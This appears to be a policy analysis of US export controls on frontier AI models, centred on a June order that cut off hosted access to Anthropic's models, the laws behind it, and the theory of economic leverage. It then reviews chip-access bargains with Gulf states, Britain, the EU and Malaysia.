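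Section 4817 requires several agencies to identify an emerging technology together, with a period for public comment, before Commerce controls it. On June 18, two Democratic and two Republican members of the House asked Lutnick whether he had followed this procedure, what evidence he had, and what would persuade him to lift the order (Office of Rep. Liccardo, *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls*, 2026).

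Jeffrey Kessler, who heads BIS, told a House hearing in July that the letter had not gone through interagency review and did not need to (S&P Global, 2026). He also said that the government had assessed the risk itself and had not acted just because of a phone call. His answer on procedure is reasonable for section 744.22, under which BIS can simply notify one company, but less convincing for section 4817, where even interim controls apply to technology that the agencies have already identified.

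A company that applies for a licence has more rights. Commerce has to decide promptly and explain any refusal to the applicant, and Congress suggested 30 days as a normal limit. In June the applicant would have been Anthropic, so an allied ministry or bank could not have demanded reasons in its own name.

When Lutnick withdrew the controls on June 30, he reserved the right to reimpose them if circumstances changed or Anthropic broke its commitments. Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026) points out that Lutnick gave no criteria for reimposing them and did not promise notice, a hearing or an appeal. The exact terms of Anthropic's commitments are secret, so outsiders cannot tell what would count as a breach.

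Anthropic negotiated rather than challenge the order in court, but one of its customers, Legion LegalTech, an American company with staff in Canada, sued on June 23. Legion argued that the order exceeded the government's powers under the export-control and emergency-powers statutes, according to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US* (2026). The government lifted the controls a week later, which removed most of the case's urgency.

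### Do free-speech protections apply?

Section 4813(b) of the Act protects speech by barring Commerce from using the Act to control things that the emergency-powers statute exempts, among them "informational materials" such as publications and films. The Harvard essay overlooks this section when it describes the exemption as a limit on sanctions that export-control law lacks. Legion relied on the section in its complaint. However, the exemption may not cover a model's answers, because the Treasury's sanctions rules protect material that already exists, and a model writes its answer only after someone asks.

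The regulations also exclude software that is already widely available, and the Harvard essay suggests this exclusion could plausibly have covered Fable. That argument conflicts somewhat with the main objection to the order, that users never receive the model, because it is hard to say that Anthropic has published a model nobody receives.

Courts considered constitutional challenges to controls on encryption code in the 1990s. In 2026 the digital-rights group EFF raised a constitutional claim against the Pentagon's treatment of Anthropic, arguing that officials were punishing an uncooperative company. Anthropic might have made a similar argument about the export order, since the government did not restrict comparable models from its rivals. Allied users would have a harder time, because the Supreme Court held in *Agency for International Development v. Alliance for Open Society International*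 (2020) that foreign organisations operating abroad have no First Amendment rights. Those users would probably need an American company or customer to bring the case.

### The arrangements built around the letter

On June 2, ten days before the letter, President Trump signed Executive Order 14409. It invites developers to give the government access to certain advanced models for up to 30 days before release. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models qualify, using benchmarks that may be classified. Developers can also work with officials to choose "trusted partners", organisations that get a model early.

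The R Street Institute's *The Fable Fiasco* argues that the June 12 letter amounted to the preclearance regime that the executive order had disclaimed. This is a fair description of the letter's practical effect, but the letter does not legally conflict with the disclaimer. According to the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, the disclaimer is only that nothing in that section of the order authorises mandatory licensing. Lutnick relied on a statute instead.

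In July the White House launched Gold Eagle, a clearinghouse for information about software vulnerabilities. The Next Web's *The White House is now deciding who gets access* cites a CNBC report that Anthropic and OpenAI now need government approval for the lists of organisations that may use their cyber models. CNBC attributed this to two people familiar with the matter, one of whom said Gold Eagle would put the White House in charge of those approvals. A White House official denied that the government approves AI releases.

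Officials presented the framework that the June order called for to the large AI companies on August 4. Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy*, pieced together its contents from reports and people familiar with it. The framework covers closed models with state-of-the-art capabilities that pose national security risks, but one of her sources said nobody had clearly defined those terms. Companies submit a nearly finished model, which stays in a high-security environment where officials log every use and even the developer's staff have limited access. The framework appears to exclude open-weight models.

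Trump and the AI companies added the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the administration's name for all AI, on September 29. Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (December 2026) that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by December 31. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due by January 31, 2027.

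| Arrangement | Does it bind companies? | What is public? | Foreign users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Executive order, June 2 | No; it directs federal agencies | The text, but benchmarks may be classified | S&P Global's summary mentions no nationality rule for trusted partners |
| Letter to Anthropic, June 12 | Yes, under criminal and civil penalties; withdrawn June 30 | Bloomberg published a copy | Needed a licence, whatever their country |
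| Gold Eagle, July | Officially no; CNBC's sources say partner lists need approval | Its launch, but no criteria for approval | If the sources are right, allied organisations on the lists need approval too |
| Voluntary framework, August | No | Unpublished; known from press reports | Nolan reports no rule on them |
| White House Accord, September 29 | No; voluntary commitments | The deadlines | The commitments Reuters described concern audits and internal controls |

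Only the letter was formally binding, and only it had an explicit rule about foreigners. Gold Eagle may matter more than the others to an ally that wants access today, but the evidence for its role consists of two anonymous sources and a denial.

### Licensing without a statute

Critics argue that these measures amount to a licensing system that Congress never passed. The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, makes the most detailed case. It points to OpenAI's limited release of GPT-5.6 and to a July 8 Axios report that the administration had approved a broad launch. It concludes that the government now sets the standards for release, the timing and the list of early users. It worries that a president could secretly use this power to favour one company or political party over another.

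Some critics on the free-market right agree. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute told Fortune that the administration was concocting a "behind-closed-doors de facto licensing regime". Christopher Padilla, who ran export administration at the Commerce Department under George W. Bush, called the policy ad hoc and transactional in CyberScoop's *US lifting export control restrictions on Anthropic's Mythos, Fable*. He thought the Biden administration's proposed rules were flawed and too complex, but still more predictable.

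The government answers that companies take part voluntarily. It also has a reasonable argument for speed, because an "is informed" letter takes effect at once, whereas a regulation needs months of consultation, and new models now appear every few weeks. Kessler told the House committee that he did not think more regulation "equates to more national security", although he expected the government to write more rules on frontier models. The lawyer Brian Egan wrote in Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* that Commerce may have no alternative to the letters unless the government is willing to consider broader safety rules for AI.

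Officials' own statements have weakened the claim that participation is voluntary. When a congressman asked how the government could make the next laboratory come forward, Kessler replied that companies now knew BIS had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models". In October Emil Michael, a senior Pentagon official, made a similar point, according to *Emil Michael says export controls can keep AI labs in line* (Stan, 2026). A company can legally decline the 30-day review, but it has good reason to expect trouble if it does.

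"Licensing" is still too strong a word, because a licensing law would specify which models need approval and what companies have to show, and would usually let them appeal a refusal. Anthropic and OpenAI have had to negotiate without any of this, and their foreign customers have had even less guidance.

### Comparable powers elsewhere

Other governments could control the export of weights, but their powers over hosted use are less clear. The UK's Export Control Act 2002 lets ministers restrict electronic transfers of technology. The EU's 2021 Dual-Use Regulation covers technology made available electronically to people outside the bloc. Member states issue the licences and can add their own controls on public security grounds. Japan's Foreign Exchange and Foreign Trade Act covers transfers of technology to non-residents and, since 2022, to some residents under strong foreign influence, an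 approach similar to the American deemed-export rule.

China's 2020 Export Control Law covers transfers from Chinese citizens and organisations to foreign ones, and China has also listed some AI techniques as restricted technology exports since that year. But Beijing would have less opportunity than Washington to withdraw access later, because Chinese laboratories such as DeepSeek and Moonshot AI publish the weights of many of their models.

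## How does control over access become bargaining leverage?

A legal power to cut off foreign users gives a government leverage over an ally only if the ally would give something up to keep its access. Economists and political scientists worked out most of the reasoning about when an ally would do so by studying trade, bank payments and sanctions.

### The power to stop trade

The economist Albert Hirschman gave the classic account of how trade creates leverage in *National Power and the Structure of Foreign Trade* (1945), with Nazi Germany's trade with eastern Europe as a leading example. Any sovereign state can stop trading with another. If doing so would hurt the other country, that country's government has a reason to keep its trading partner happy, even without a threat. Hirschman called this the influence effect.

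The size of the effect depends first on how much the country gains from the trade, because it would lose that gain if the trade stopped. A supplier can therefore increase its influence by offering generous terms. Germany paid more than world prices for eastern European exports, although Hirschman denied that influence required such subsidies. The effect also depends on how long the country would need to find another supplier and how painful the change would be. Finally, some people inside the country come to depend on the trade and will lobby against a break. A German software company whose product runs on an American model would lose customers in a cut-off, so it would probably press the German government to settle, even at someone else's expense.

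The economist Barry Eichengreen argues on interest.co.nz that Trump's strategy is the one Hirschman described, with leverage from a large home market and a lead in high technology. Hirschman later criticised his own book for ending its analysis at the imbalance between countries. In *Beyond asymmetry* (1978), he argued that the dependent country usually cares more about escaping than the dominant country cares about preventing it, so the imbalance gives the weaker country a motive to end its dependence.

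### Chokepoints and surveillance

Hirschman was mostly concerned with pairs of countries. Farrell and Newman (2019), in *Weaponised interdependence*, looked at networks that connect many countries through a few hubs. SWIFT, the Belgian cooperative that carries payment messages between banks, served about 500 firms in 22 countries in 1977 and some 11,000 institutions in more than 200 countries by 2016. Each bank that joined made the service more useful to the others and made leaving harder. A government with authority over such a hub can read what passes through it, which Farrell and Newman call the panopticon effect, or shut others out, which they call the chokepoint effect. Drezner (2020), in *The Uses and Abuses of Weaponized Interdependence*, describes the result as a bargaining advantage that comes from an actor's position in a network.

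To turn authority over a hub into leverage, a government also needs laws and agencies that let it give the hub orders. In 2019 Farrell and Newman thought the US had these for finance but not for the internet. American agencies could collect data from technology companies, but they had no good way to make those companies cut other countries off, and several administrations had thought an open internet served American interests better. The Commerce Department's letter to Anthropic in June 2026 filled that gap for one company, at least until the department withdrew the order 18 days later.

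Farrell and Newman's theory only partly fits frontier models. A bank gains little from other banks using the same model, so it can move to a rival laboratory more easily than it could leave SWIFT. Farrell and Newman accept that their argument does not work for markets such as oil, where buyers can choose among many sellers and nobody controls a chokepoint. But the strongest closed models come from a handful of American companies, all subject to US law. A British bank that moves from Anthropic to OpenAI is no longer exposed to Anthropic's decisions, but the US government could still restrict its access.

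The panopticon effect may matter too. Under the PRISM surveillance programme, the US government could compel technology companies to hand over records on non-Americans. An ally's queries to a Mythos-class model, which Anthropic stores for 30 days, could reveal which flaws the ally has found in its own systems and how heavily it relies on the model. Knowing the ally's reliance would help the US government decide how much to ask for. Whether US agencies have ever requested such records is not public.

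### Why an ally may concede more than an enemy

*The Sanctions Paradox* (Drezner, 1999) argues that sanctions have a poor reputation partly because scholars study the wrong cases, since the famous ones involve enemies. A country that gives in to an enemy loses what it concedes and also enters the next dispute weaker and with a reputation for yielding. An ally expects fewer future disputes, so it cares more about the immediate loss of trade and is readier to settle.

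Drezner contrasts Iraq with Israel. UN sanctions after 1990 cost Iraq about half its national product, but it still did not leave Kuwait. The first Bush administration withheld $10 billion in loan guarantees to make Israel stop building new settlements in the occupied territories. Prime Minister Yitzhak Shamir refused and lost the 1992 election, and his successor, Yitzhak Rabin, agreed to a freeze. The US also pressed both Koreas to abandon nuclear weapons programmes, and Drezner estimates that refusing would have cost each country roughly the same. South Korea gave way in the 1970s, while North Korea held out in the 1990s until it was offered something in return.

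These comparisons don't show that a threat would work against every ally. Drezner argues that governments threaten allies only when the ally would lose a lot and they would lose little, so the threats that occur are the ones most likely to succeed. South Korea also relied on American troops, so it is hard to say how much the economic threat achieved alone. Drezner also treats each side's expectation of future conflict as fixed before the dispute begins, though he admits that a dispute might change it. This assumption is the weakest part of his argument when applied to AI access, because an ally that has lost access to a model once may start to expect more disputes, and it would then bargain more like an enemy.

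Drezner also found that governments coerce their allies quietly. The US did not publicise its pressure on South Korea until afterwards, and South Korea refused to comment. Central Asian states under Russian economic pressure in the 1990s also mostly avoided complaining in public. The absence of any published American demand on an ally over AI access is therefore weaker evidence that no demand was made than it would be if the country were an adversary.

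### Five conditions

Together, these accounts suggest five conditions for turning control over access into leverage. The first two determine how much an ally would lose, the next two whether a threat is believable, and the last whether giving in makes sense.

| Condition | Test |
|---|---|
| The ally has no good substitute | Could it do the same work next month without any supplier that the threatening government controls? |
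| The ally needs the capability | Would something its government cares about get noticeably worse during a cut-off of several months? |
| The supplier can withdraw access quickly and selectively | Could it cut off this ally within days and leave everyone else connected? |
| The supplier can bear the cost | If the ally refused, would the supplier still carry out the threat? |
| The demand is clear, and meeting it restores access | Can the ally's officials write down what they have to do, and do they believe access would follow? |

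An ally's need for a model is easy to confuse with its lack of substitutes. A model far ahead of every rival may still give the country that controls it little leverage if the ally mostly uses it for convenience. Losing access would hardly affect a ministry that uses the model to draft letters. It would matter more to an agency that uses it to find flaws in hospital software, but only if the agency has engineers to fix them.

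Hosted access is easy to withdraw quickly but harder to withdraw selectively. In June the cut-off also reached Americans, which made the policy more damaging to the government that had ordered it. With a list of approved organisations, a government could remove one British bank without any American customer noticing.

The last condition comes from the definition of economic coercion that Drezner uses, in which a government threatens to disrupt trade unless the target meets a stated political demand. An ally cannot meet a demand it does not know, and it has little reason to make a first concession if it expects new demands after every one. Commerce kept the right to reimpose its controls on Anthropic without stating the criteria for doing so. This helps keep a company cautious, but it makes it harder to promise an ally that a deal will last.

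The supplier also has to choose whether to threaten firms or their government. In *The Targets of Geoeconomic Coercion* (2026), the economists Clayton, Maggiori and Schreger imagine the US threatening export controls to make a small European country drop technology from China's Huawei. If the US threatens firms one at a time, each firm counts only its own loss. As some firms drop the technology, it becomes less useful to the rest, who then give way more easily. A government would consider that wider effect and resist harder. But it can also make concessions that firms cannot, including on behalf of companies that buy nothing from the US. For example, a French bank might change its suppliers under pressure, but only the French state can repeal a tax.

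### A worked example with invented numbers

The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose that a year's access to a restricted model is worth 100 to an ally after it pays the normal price. Its outside option, the best it could do without the supplier, is worth 70. The supplier threatens to cut off access unless the ally makes a concession that would leave it worse off by *c* each year. The ally gets 100 − *c* if it agrees and 70 if it refuses, so it should never concede more than 30.

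This follows *A Theory of Economic Coercion and Fragmentation* (Clayton, Maggiori and Schreger, 2026), which measures a supplier's power by the gap between what the target has with access and what it has without. The 30 is a ceiling on what the ally would concede, and the ally may concede less if the supplier would also lose from a cut-off. The ceiling also changes over time. In the first weeks after a cut-off, before staff have moved to another tool, the outside option might be worth only 40 at an annual rate, which would raise the ceiling to 60. A threat is therefore strongest when the ally needs the model immediately, for example during a cyberattack.

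Now suppose that the ally can spend 4 a year on an alternative that raises its outside option to 85. The ceiling falls to 15, so a small outlay halves the supplier's leverage. Whether the ally should make it depends on what it fears. Take the risk of a cut-off first, and let *p* be the chance that the ally loses access for a given year, whatever it does:

- Without the investment, it expects 100(1 − *p*) + 70*p*, or 100 − 30*p*.
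- With the investment, it expects 100(1 − *p*) + 85*p* − 4, or 96 − 15*p*.

The investment is better when 15*p* is greater than 4, which means *p* must be above 4/15, or about 27 per cent. That is a high risk of a cut-off to assign to a friendly supplier, and the calculation assumes that the cut-off lasts all year. If losses build up evenly, an 18-day cut-off like the one in June makes the alternative worth only about 0.7 rather than 15. Even one such cut-off every year would not justify spending 4. An ally that invests because of June must be worried about a longer cut-off, a badly timed one, or demands from the supplier.

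Demands change the calculation because the ally makes concessions but keeps its access. If it expects to concede the full 30 every year, it keeps 70 without the investment and 81 with it. If it expects to concede a smaller share of the ceiling, the investment is worthwhile once that share exceeds 4/15, the same threshold as before.

The ally cannot observe the risk of a cut-off, so it estimates it from how the supplier behaves. Suppose it starts at 10 per cent and holds that view as firmly as if it had watched for ten years and seen one cut-off. If the supplier then cuts it off for a year, its estimate rises to two in eleven, or 18 per cent. A second ally also starts at 10 per cent but has the equivalent of only five years' evidence, so each new year moves its estimate further.

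| Cut-offs in successive years | Estimate with ten years' evidence | Estimate with five years' evidence |
|---|---|---|
| None yet | 10% | 10% |
| One | 18% | 25% |
| Two | 25% | 36% |
| Three | 31% | 44% |

The first ally's estimate passes 27 per cent after the third cut-off, and the second ally's does so after the second. A threat that the ally gives in to should raise the estimate in much the same way, because it shows that the supplier was probably prepared to act. Quiet years lower the estimate only slowly, and one quiet year after the first cut-off takes the first ally from 18 per cent to 17. The June order seems to have been the first of its kind, so allied governments have little evidence and are probably more like the second ally. Once an ally has built its alternative, it is unlikely to give it up because the supplier behaves well.

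A supplier can do better by limiting its own demands. If it always demands as much as it can, the ally invests, and the supplier gets 15 while the ally keeps 81. If the supplier instead makes a binding promise never to ask for more than 18, the ally can keep 82 without investing. That is better than 81, so the ally does not invest, and the supplier gets 18. Both gain because the ally does not spend the 4 on investing. Clayton and colleagues reach the same conclusion in their full model, where a dominant country benefits from rules that bind only itself. The difficulty is making the promise believable, because a government that can act by private letter is not very firmly bound.

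Clayton and colleagues also find that power rises steeply as a supplier approaches complete control of an input. The difference between controlling 95 per cent and 85 per cent is large, because a medium-sized country may be able to get by on the extra 10 per cent. This gives an ally reason to diversify modestly rather than seek complete self-sufficiency, which the economists think would waste much of the gain from sharing one system. Farrell and Newman expect a supplier that uses chokepoints heavily to drive others away, and they think west European allies are the most likely to build real alternatives.

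### Leverage, protective denial and favouritism

A supplier may withhold a model without wanting anything from the ally. In protective denial, it fears that someone will misuse or copy the model, or wants to secure its own systems first. No concession on trade or tax would secure access, because the supplier does not want the ally to have the model yet. In favouritism, the supplier wants its home firms to have a better tool than their foreign competitors. A supplier seeking leverage is willing to grant access and is negotiating over what the ally will give in return.

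Officials' stated reasons for granting or restricting access are poor evidence of their motives. US export-control law allows controls on national security or foreign policy grounds, so officials are likely to cite one of these whatever their real reason. Who gets access, and what happened just before they got it, are better evidence.

The best evidence of leverage would be a demand unrelated to the model's security, followed by access soon after the ally met it. A useful comparison would be between two allies with similar security, one of which conceded and got the model while the other refused and did not. If the supplier is restricting access for protection, access should depend on risk. Foreign organisations that the supplier can identify and inspect should get access before anonymous domestic users, equally capable models from other laboratories should face the same limits, and the restriction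 should end when someone fixes the fault. A sign of favouritism would be that foreign companies met every security requirement and were still denied access while their American competitors got it. Evidence that those competitors had lobbied for the restriction would strengthen the case for favouritism.

On this basis, the June cut-off looks most like protective denial, because officials turned allies down without asking for anything in return. The first exemption, for a list of American organisations, could be protective denial, since Washington can check American organisations more easily, but it fits favouritism equally well. To tell which it was, we would need to know whether comparable foreign organisations asked to join the list and, if so, why officials refused them.

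The categories can also overlap. Asking an ally to remove Huawei equipment in return for access to a model would be leverage, even if the motive was security. So would asking it to stop subsidising its own AI developer, though this would mainly benefit American firms. Clayton and colleagues predict the second kind of demand, because a supplier that weakens the target's alternatives can ask for more later. Protective denial can turn into leverage too, because once an ally has lost access, any official with a grievance against it can try to attach a condition to restoring access.

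Leverage is hardest to detect when nobody makes a demand, which is the case Hirschman started with. A government that wants to keep its access to a restricted model might quietly drop a digital tax or soften a ruling against an American company. Outsiders would see only the change of policy, and would need the government's internal papers or its officials' testimony to connect it to the model.

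## What have governments asked for in return for AI access?

Most of the public bargains over AI access concern chips, the processors that train and run the models. A country that wants its own large data centres needs tens of thousands of these chips, and most of the best come from the American company Nvidia. The US has required licences to sell the best chips to China since 2022 and to much of the Middle East since 2023. Governments that want these licences have had to negotiate, and in several cases they have published part of what they agreed.

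### The AI Diffusion Rule

The Biden administration came closest to setting fixed terms. Its AI Diffusion Rule, issued a week before it left office in January 2025, sorted countries into three groups. Eighteen close allies and partners could buy advanced chips without limit, according to the White House's *Ensuring U.S. Security and Economic Strength in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2025). Countries under US arms embargoes, such as China and Russia, still could not buy them. Every other country could import the equivalent of up to 50,000 advanced chips, and orders of up to about 1,700 did not count toward that cap.

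A government in the middle group could double its cap to 100,000 chips by signing an arrangement that aligned its export controls, clean energy and technology security efforts with those of the US. A company based in one of these countries could buy more, up to 320,000 chips over two years, if it met American security standards.

The rule also covered the weights of the most powerful closed models, those trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Companies could send them only to organisations based in the favoured countries, under strict cybersecurity standards. The rule did not restrict open-weight models, and foreign customers could have kept using closed models through hosted access. Officials wanted the most advanced models and chip clusters to go to those willing to accept safety and security conditions, according to *Tougher Export Controls, New License Exceptions Aim to Protect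 AI*, a summary by the law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg.

*The Trump Administration May Be About to Repeal the AI Diffusion Rule* (Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy, 2025), from the Carnegie Endowment, a Washington think tank, describes the rule as a compromise between controlling AI, promoting American products and gaining leverage over undecided countries. It criticises the rule for leaving Israel, Poland and Switzerland in the middle group and for not mentioning any way to move up. It recommends that officials open such a route but not specify exactly which reforms would earn promotion, so that they keep their bargaining power. However, a government that does not know which reforms are required cannot easily persuade its parliament to pass them.

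No government ever got extra chips this way. The requirements were due to start on May 15, 2025, and the Commerce Department abandoned them two days earlier. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Department of Commerce Announces Rescission of Biden-Era Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Rule* (2025) argues that the rule would have stifled innovation and damaged relations with dozens of countries by reducing them to "second-tier status". On the same day that it removed the caps on American chips, the bureau made the main alternative to Nvidia's chips less attractive by warning industry about the risks of using Ascend chips from China's Huawei.

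BIS formally deleted the rule and removed the list entry for model weights in November 2026, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). The entry was therefore still in the regulations during the June cut-off, but BIS had told its staff not to enforce it, and Lutnick relied on other provisions.

### Chips for investment in the Gulf

Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy had warned against replacing the rule with country-by-country deals. They thought the administration would struggle to negotiate dozens at once and might give away valuable technology for "illusory trade concessions". Two days after it dropped the rule, the administration announced a deal with the United Arab Emirates.

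According to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Secures $200 Billion in New U.S.-UAE Deals* (2025), the UAE committed to invest in, build or finance data centres in the US at least as large and powerful as those in the UAE. It also committed to bring its national security regulations closer to American ones, with strong protections against diversion of US technology. The UAE Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *UAE/US Framework on Advanced Technology Cooperation* (2025) describes a one-gigawatt data centre as the first part of a planned five-gigawatt cluster in Abu Dhabi that would meet US security standards. The Commerce Department said that the Emirati company G42 would build the campus.

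NDTV's *Trump Team Approves Nvidia Chip Sales For US Projects In UAE* (2025), a syndicated Bloomberg report, cites unnamed sources who put the number of chips at up to 500,000 a year, with a fifth for G42. The sources also said that the UAE would match the value of the chips it received with investment, dollar for dollar. The public commitment instead compares the size of data centres.

The US approved the chips in stages. The first licences came in October 2025, nearly five months after the deal, and covered only American companies operating in the UAE, such as Oracle. A US official told Bloomberg that the licences followed concrete Emirati plans for a matching investment. On November 19 the Commerce Department approved up to 35,000 of Nvidia's GB300 chips for G42, about a third of the 100,000 a year the company expected, if both figures count chips the same way. In his statement welcoming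 the approval, the Emirati ambassador also mentioned his country's investments in American data centres and chip factories (Al Otaiba, 2025, *Statement by Ambassador Yousef Al Otaiba on U.S. Commerce Department Authorization*).

Some Trump officials thought the US had asked for too little in return, especially on China, when it raised the number of chips it planned to approve from about 100,000 a year to 500,000. They also thought the security conditions lacked detail. Under Biden, G42 had obtained a partnership with Microsoft largely by promising to cut its ties with Huawei, a far more specific concession than aligning regulations.

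The White House adviser David Sacks defended the deal by arguing that the earlier restrictions had pushed Gulf countries towards China. The sceptics seem to have had the stronger case in 2025, because Huawei was offering Emirati customers only a few thousand older chips and remote access to better ones in China. With such a weak alternative, the UAE could probably have conceded more. But the US also wanted a very large amount of money, which only a few countries could supply.

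Saudi Arabia got its approval on the same day as the UAE, and Humain, a state-backed AI company, could also buy up to 35,000 chips. The Commerce Department's *Statement on UAE and Saudi Chip Exports* made both approvals conditional on security and reporting requirements and did not mention investment. But the day before, during Crown Prince Mohammed bin Salman's visit to Washington, Saudi Arabia had raised its US investment pledge from $600 billion to almost $1 trillion. This timing is the main evidence that Saudi investment helped to secure the chips. The Middle East Institute's *US Authorizes Chips for the UAE Saudi Arabia* (2026) treats the approvals as a core part of Trump's "Compute Diplomacy".

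The administration has even sold access to a rival. In December 2025 Trump announced that Nvidia could sell its H200 chips to China if the US government received a 25% fee, and BIS changed its licensing policy to match in January, according to the law firm Pillsbury. An article in Lawfare reports that Beijing then discouraged Chinese laboratories from buying the chips, which were better than domestic ones, to steer demand to Chinese manufacturers. China's preference for independence over performance limits what the US can get from it in return for chips.

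### The Technology Prosperity Deal with Britain

Britain and the US signed the Technology Prosperity Deal, a non-binding memorandum on AI, civil nuclear power and quantum technology, during Trump's state visit in September 2025. On AI, the two governments promised joint research and closer work between their AI security institutes, including on understanding the most advanced models. American technology companies announced about £31 billion of investment in Britain around the same time.

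The memorandum's public text includes the unusual condition that it take effect alongside "substantive progress" on a separate trade agreement, the Economic Prosperity Deal of May 2025. In December 2025 the New York Times and the Financial Times reported that Washington had suspended the technology deal. Officials told the press that the reason was dissatisfaction with Britain's progress on trade. The reported complaints concerned Britain's digital services tax and food standards, neither of which relates to AI.

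Britain did not lose its early access to American models as a result. The UK's AI Security Institute still tested Mythos Preview the following spring, under its voluntary arrangements with the laboratories. To use that access as leverage, US officials would have had to pressure the companies.

### Europe's digital rules, trade and defence

In a joint trade statement with the US on August 21, 2025, the EU said it intended to buy at least $40 billion of American AI chips and planned to adopt technology security requirements in line with those of the US. The US said it would try to facilitate the exports once the requirements were in place. By then, most European buyers did not need a licence because BIS had stopped enforcing the Diffusion Rule, so the EU mainly gained some assurance that this would continue.

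Four days later, Trump made the most direct public link between AI hardware and digital regulation when he threatened tariffs and export restrictions on American chips against any country that kept digital taxes or rules he considered discriminatory. He named no country, but the EU has the best-known set of such rules. When BIS added new chip restrictions in November 2026, it gave smuggling as the reason and included no EU country.

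American officials have mostly used tariffs to press Europe on these rules. In November 2025 Lutnick told EU ministers that tariff relief on steel and aluminium depended on changes to their digital regulations, and in June 2026 Trump threatened tariffs on French wine over France's digital tax. Tariffs are easier to use because the government can impose them without depriving American chip makers or laboratories of customers.

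Europeans nevertheless expect digital rules to come up when they ask for access to models. As the June controls ended, the European Commission was preparing a technology dialogue with Washington that was due to cover frontier models, chip supply and cybersecurity. Its spokesperson, Thomas Regnier, said the EU's "sovereign legislation is not up for negotiation", according to Axios' *Trump puts allies on notice*. His remark suggests that the Commission was worried about being asked to change its rules, but it does not establish that anyone had asked.

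The week before, the EU and several European governments had joined Pax Silica, an American-led effort to secure supply chains for AI and critical minerals. The State Department launched it in December 2025 with Japan, South Korea and Britain among the first members. Washington was still withholding Fable 5 and Mythos 5 from Europeans when these governments signed, and it lifted the controls within days. The timing suggests that joining helped them get access, but doesn't prove it.

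The evidence is against the idea that US officials used the models to get signatures. The US lifted the controls for every country at once, whether or not it had joined, and ENISA still waited until September for Mythos 5. Axios describes the administration signing supply-chain deals with Europe while denying it technology, and presents the two policies as contradictory parts of a transactional approach to alliances. If officials had wanted signatures in return for access, they could have said so quietly and restored European access first.

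Defence spending is an even weaker example. Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy listed higher military budgets among the things the US could demand in return for chips, along with lower tariffs, divestment from China and looser rules for American technology companies. Agreements since then have touched on the other three in some form, but none of the bargains described here includes military spending. NATO members agreed in June 2025 to raise their defence and security spending to 5% of national output by 2035, but they were responding to the threat that America might not defend them.

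### The American AI Exports Program

The exports programme differs in that the government makes its demands mainly of companies. Trump created it by executive order in July 2025 to promote complete packages of American AI to foreign buyers. In April 2026 the Commerce Department invited groups of companies to propose packages covering five layers: chips and data centre equipment, data systems, models, security, and applications. The selected groups get a place on an official menu and may get help with export licences, financing and introductions to foreign governments.

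The International Trade Administration's *American AI Exports Program; Call for Proposals for Pre-Set Consortia* (2026) sets the conditions for export packages. A proposal meets the test for American content if at least 51% of the value of its hardware comes from the US. The model's owner should normally be at least 51% American, though officials can make an exception for a partner country's leading AI company when the package is for that country. No member, subcontractor or local partner may be from a "country of concern", a legal category that includes China, and the Commerce Department will not approve packages with open-weight models from such countries. A foreign government that buys a package therefore accepts a supply chain with almost no Chinese companies, but it does not have to change its own laws.

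American officials present this as a way for other countries to gain independence. At the India AI Impact Summit in February 2026, Trump's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, told governments to aim for "strategic autonomy" rather than full self-sufficiency, according to the White House's *U.S. Promotes AI Adoption, Sovereignty, and Exports at India AI Impact Summit* (2026). He said countries could build on American technology while keeping sensitive data within their borders, and he urged them to reject global governance of AI. Keeping data at home would not have protected anyone from a cut-off like the one in June.

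Critics doubt that the AI exports programme changes much. In *It's Not Too late to Fix the AI Exports Program*, Winter-Levy and Tawil (2026) argue that the administration should use it for economic statecraft, not to approve deals that industry would pursue anyway. The terms of the call for proposals support their criticism. Companies don't need to name a buyer, officials don't rank the proposals, and the Commerce Department will approve any proposal it judges to be in the national interest. A proposal does have a stronger case if American support could sway a buyer choosing between American technology and technology from a country of concern. But officials can approve a package for any market, including a loyal customer such as Japan.

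The programme gives American diplomats limited leverage because approval does not guarantee an export licence or financing. They can offer a foreign government a faster review, but they cannot offer secure supply through the programme alone.

### New chip licences for five countries

In November 2026 the administration returned to something like the Diffusion Rule's middle group. Since November 19, exporters have needed a licence to send advanced AI chips to Brazil, Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand, a US treaty ally. The administration chose these countries because Lutnick found that they presented a "higher-than-normal risk" of diversion (Johnson 2026, *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*).

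The same rule restricts chips for data centres anywhere in the world that rent large amounts of computing power to Chinese companies, with a threshold of roughly 760 of Nvidia's H100 chips. BIS had already said in May that supplying a Chinese company's subsidiary abroad required a licence, according to Greenberg Traurig's *Enforcement Pause Has Limits*, but a Chinese company could rent chips remotely instead of owning them. Officials were also under pressure over Megaspeed, a Singapore-based firm accused of sending Nvidia chips on to China.

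Buyers headquartered in America do not need the new licences for the five countries, though exporters have to report the sales. Google can therefore equip a data centre in Malaysia more easily than a Malaysian company can. BIS may find American companies easier to police, or the administration may want them to win the business. The administration had already made its preference for American operators clear in 2025, when Lutnick told lawmakers that allies could buy AI chips if an approved American company ran the data centre and the cloud service.

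Malaysia has attracted nearly $100 billion in data centre investment since 2021, according to CNA's *Malaysia says data centres must comply with US AI chip rules* (2026), so it has a lot to lose. The Straits Times' *Malaysia agrees to US chip export rule for American firms* (2026) reports that the US wanted chips that American companies make in Malaysia to go only to the US. Prime Minister Anwar Ibrahim told parliament on December 1 that he had agreed to this, but that he would not accept a similar limit on companies from China or elsewhere, or any condition that stopped those companies from investing in Malaysia.

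Foreign leaders rarely describe an American demand and their answer to it in public, as Anwar did here. The demand appears to come from the wider trade negotiations rather than the November rule, because it concerns chips leaving Malaysia and the rule covers chips going there. Anwar discussed the demand and the rule as part of the same talks, and said Malaysia had no other choice if it wanted to advance its chip industry. But he did not say the US had offered easier licences in return.

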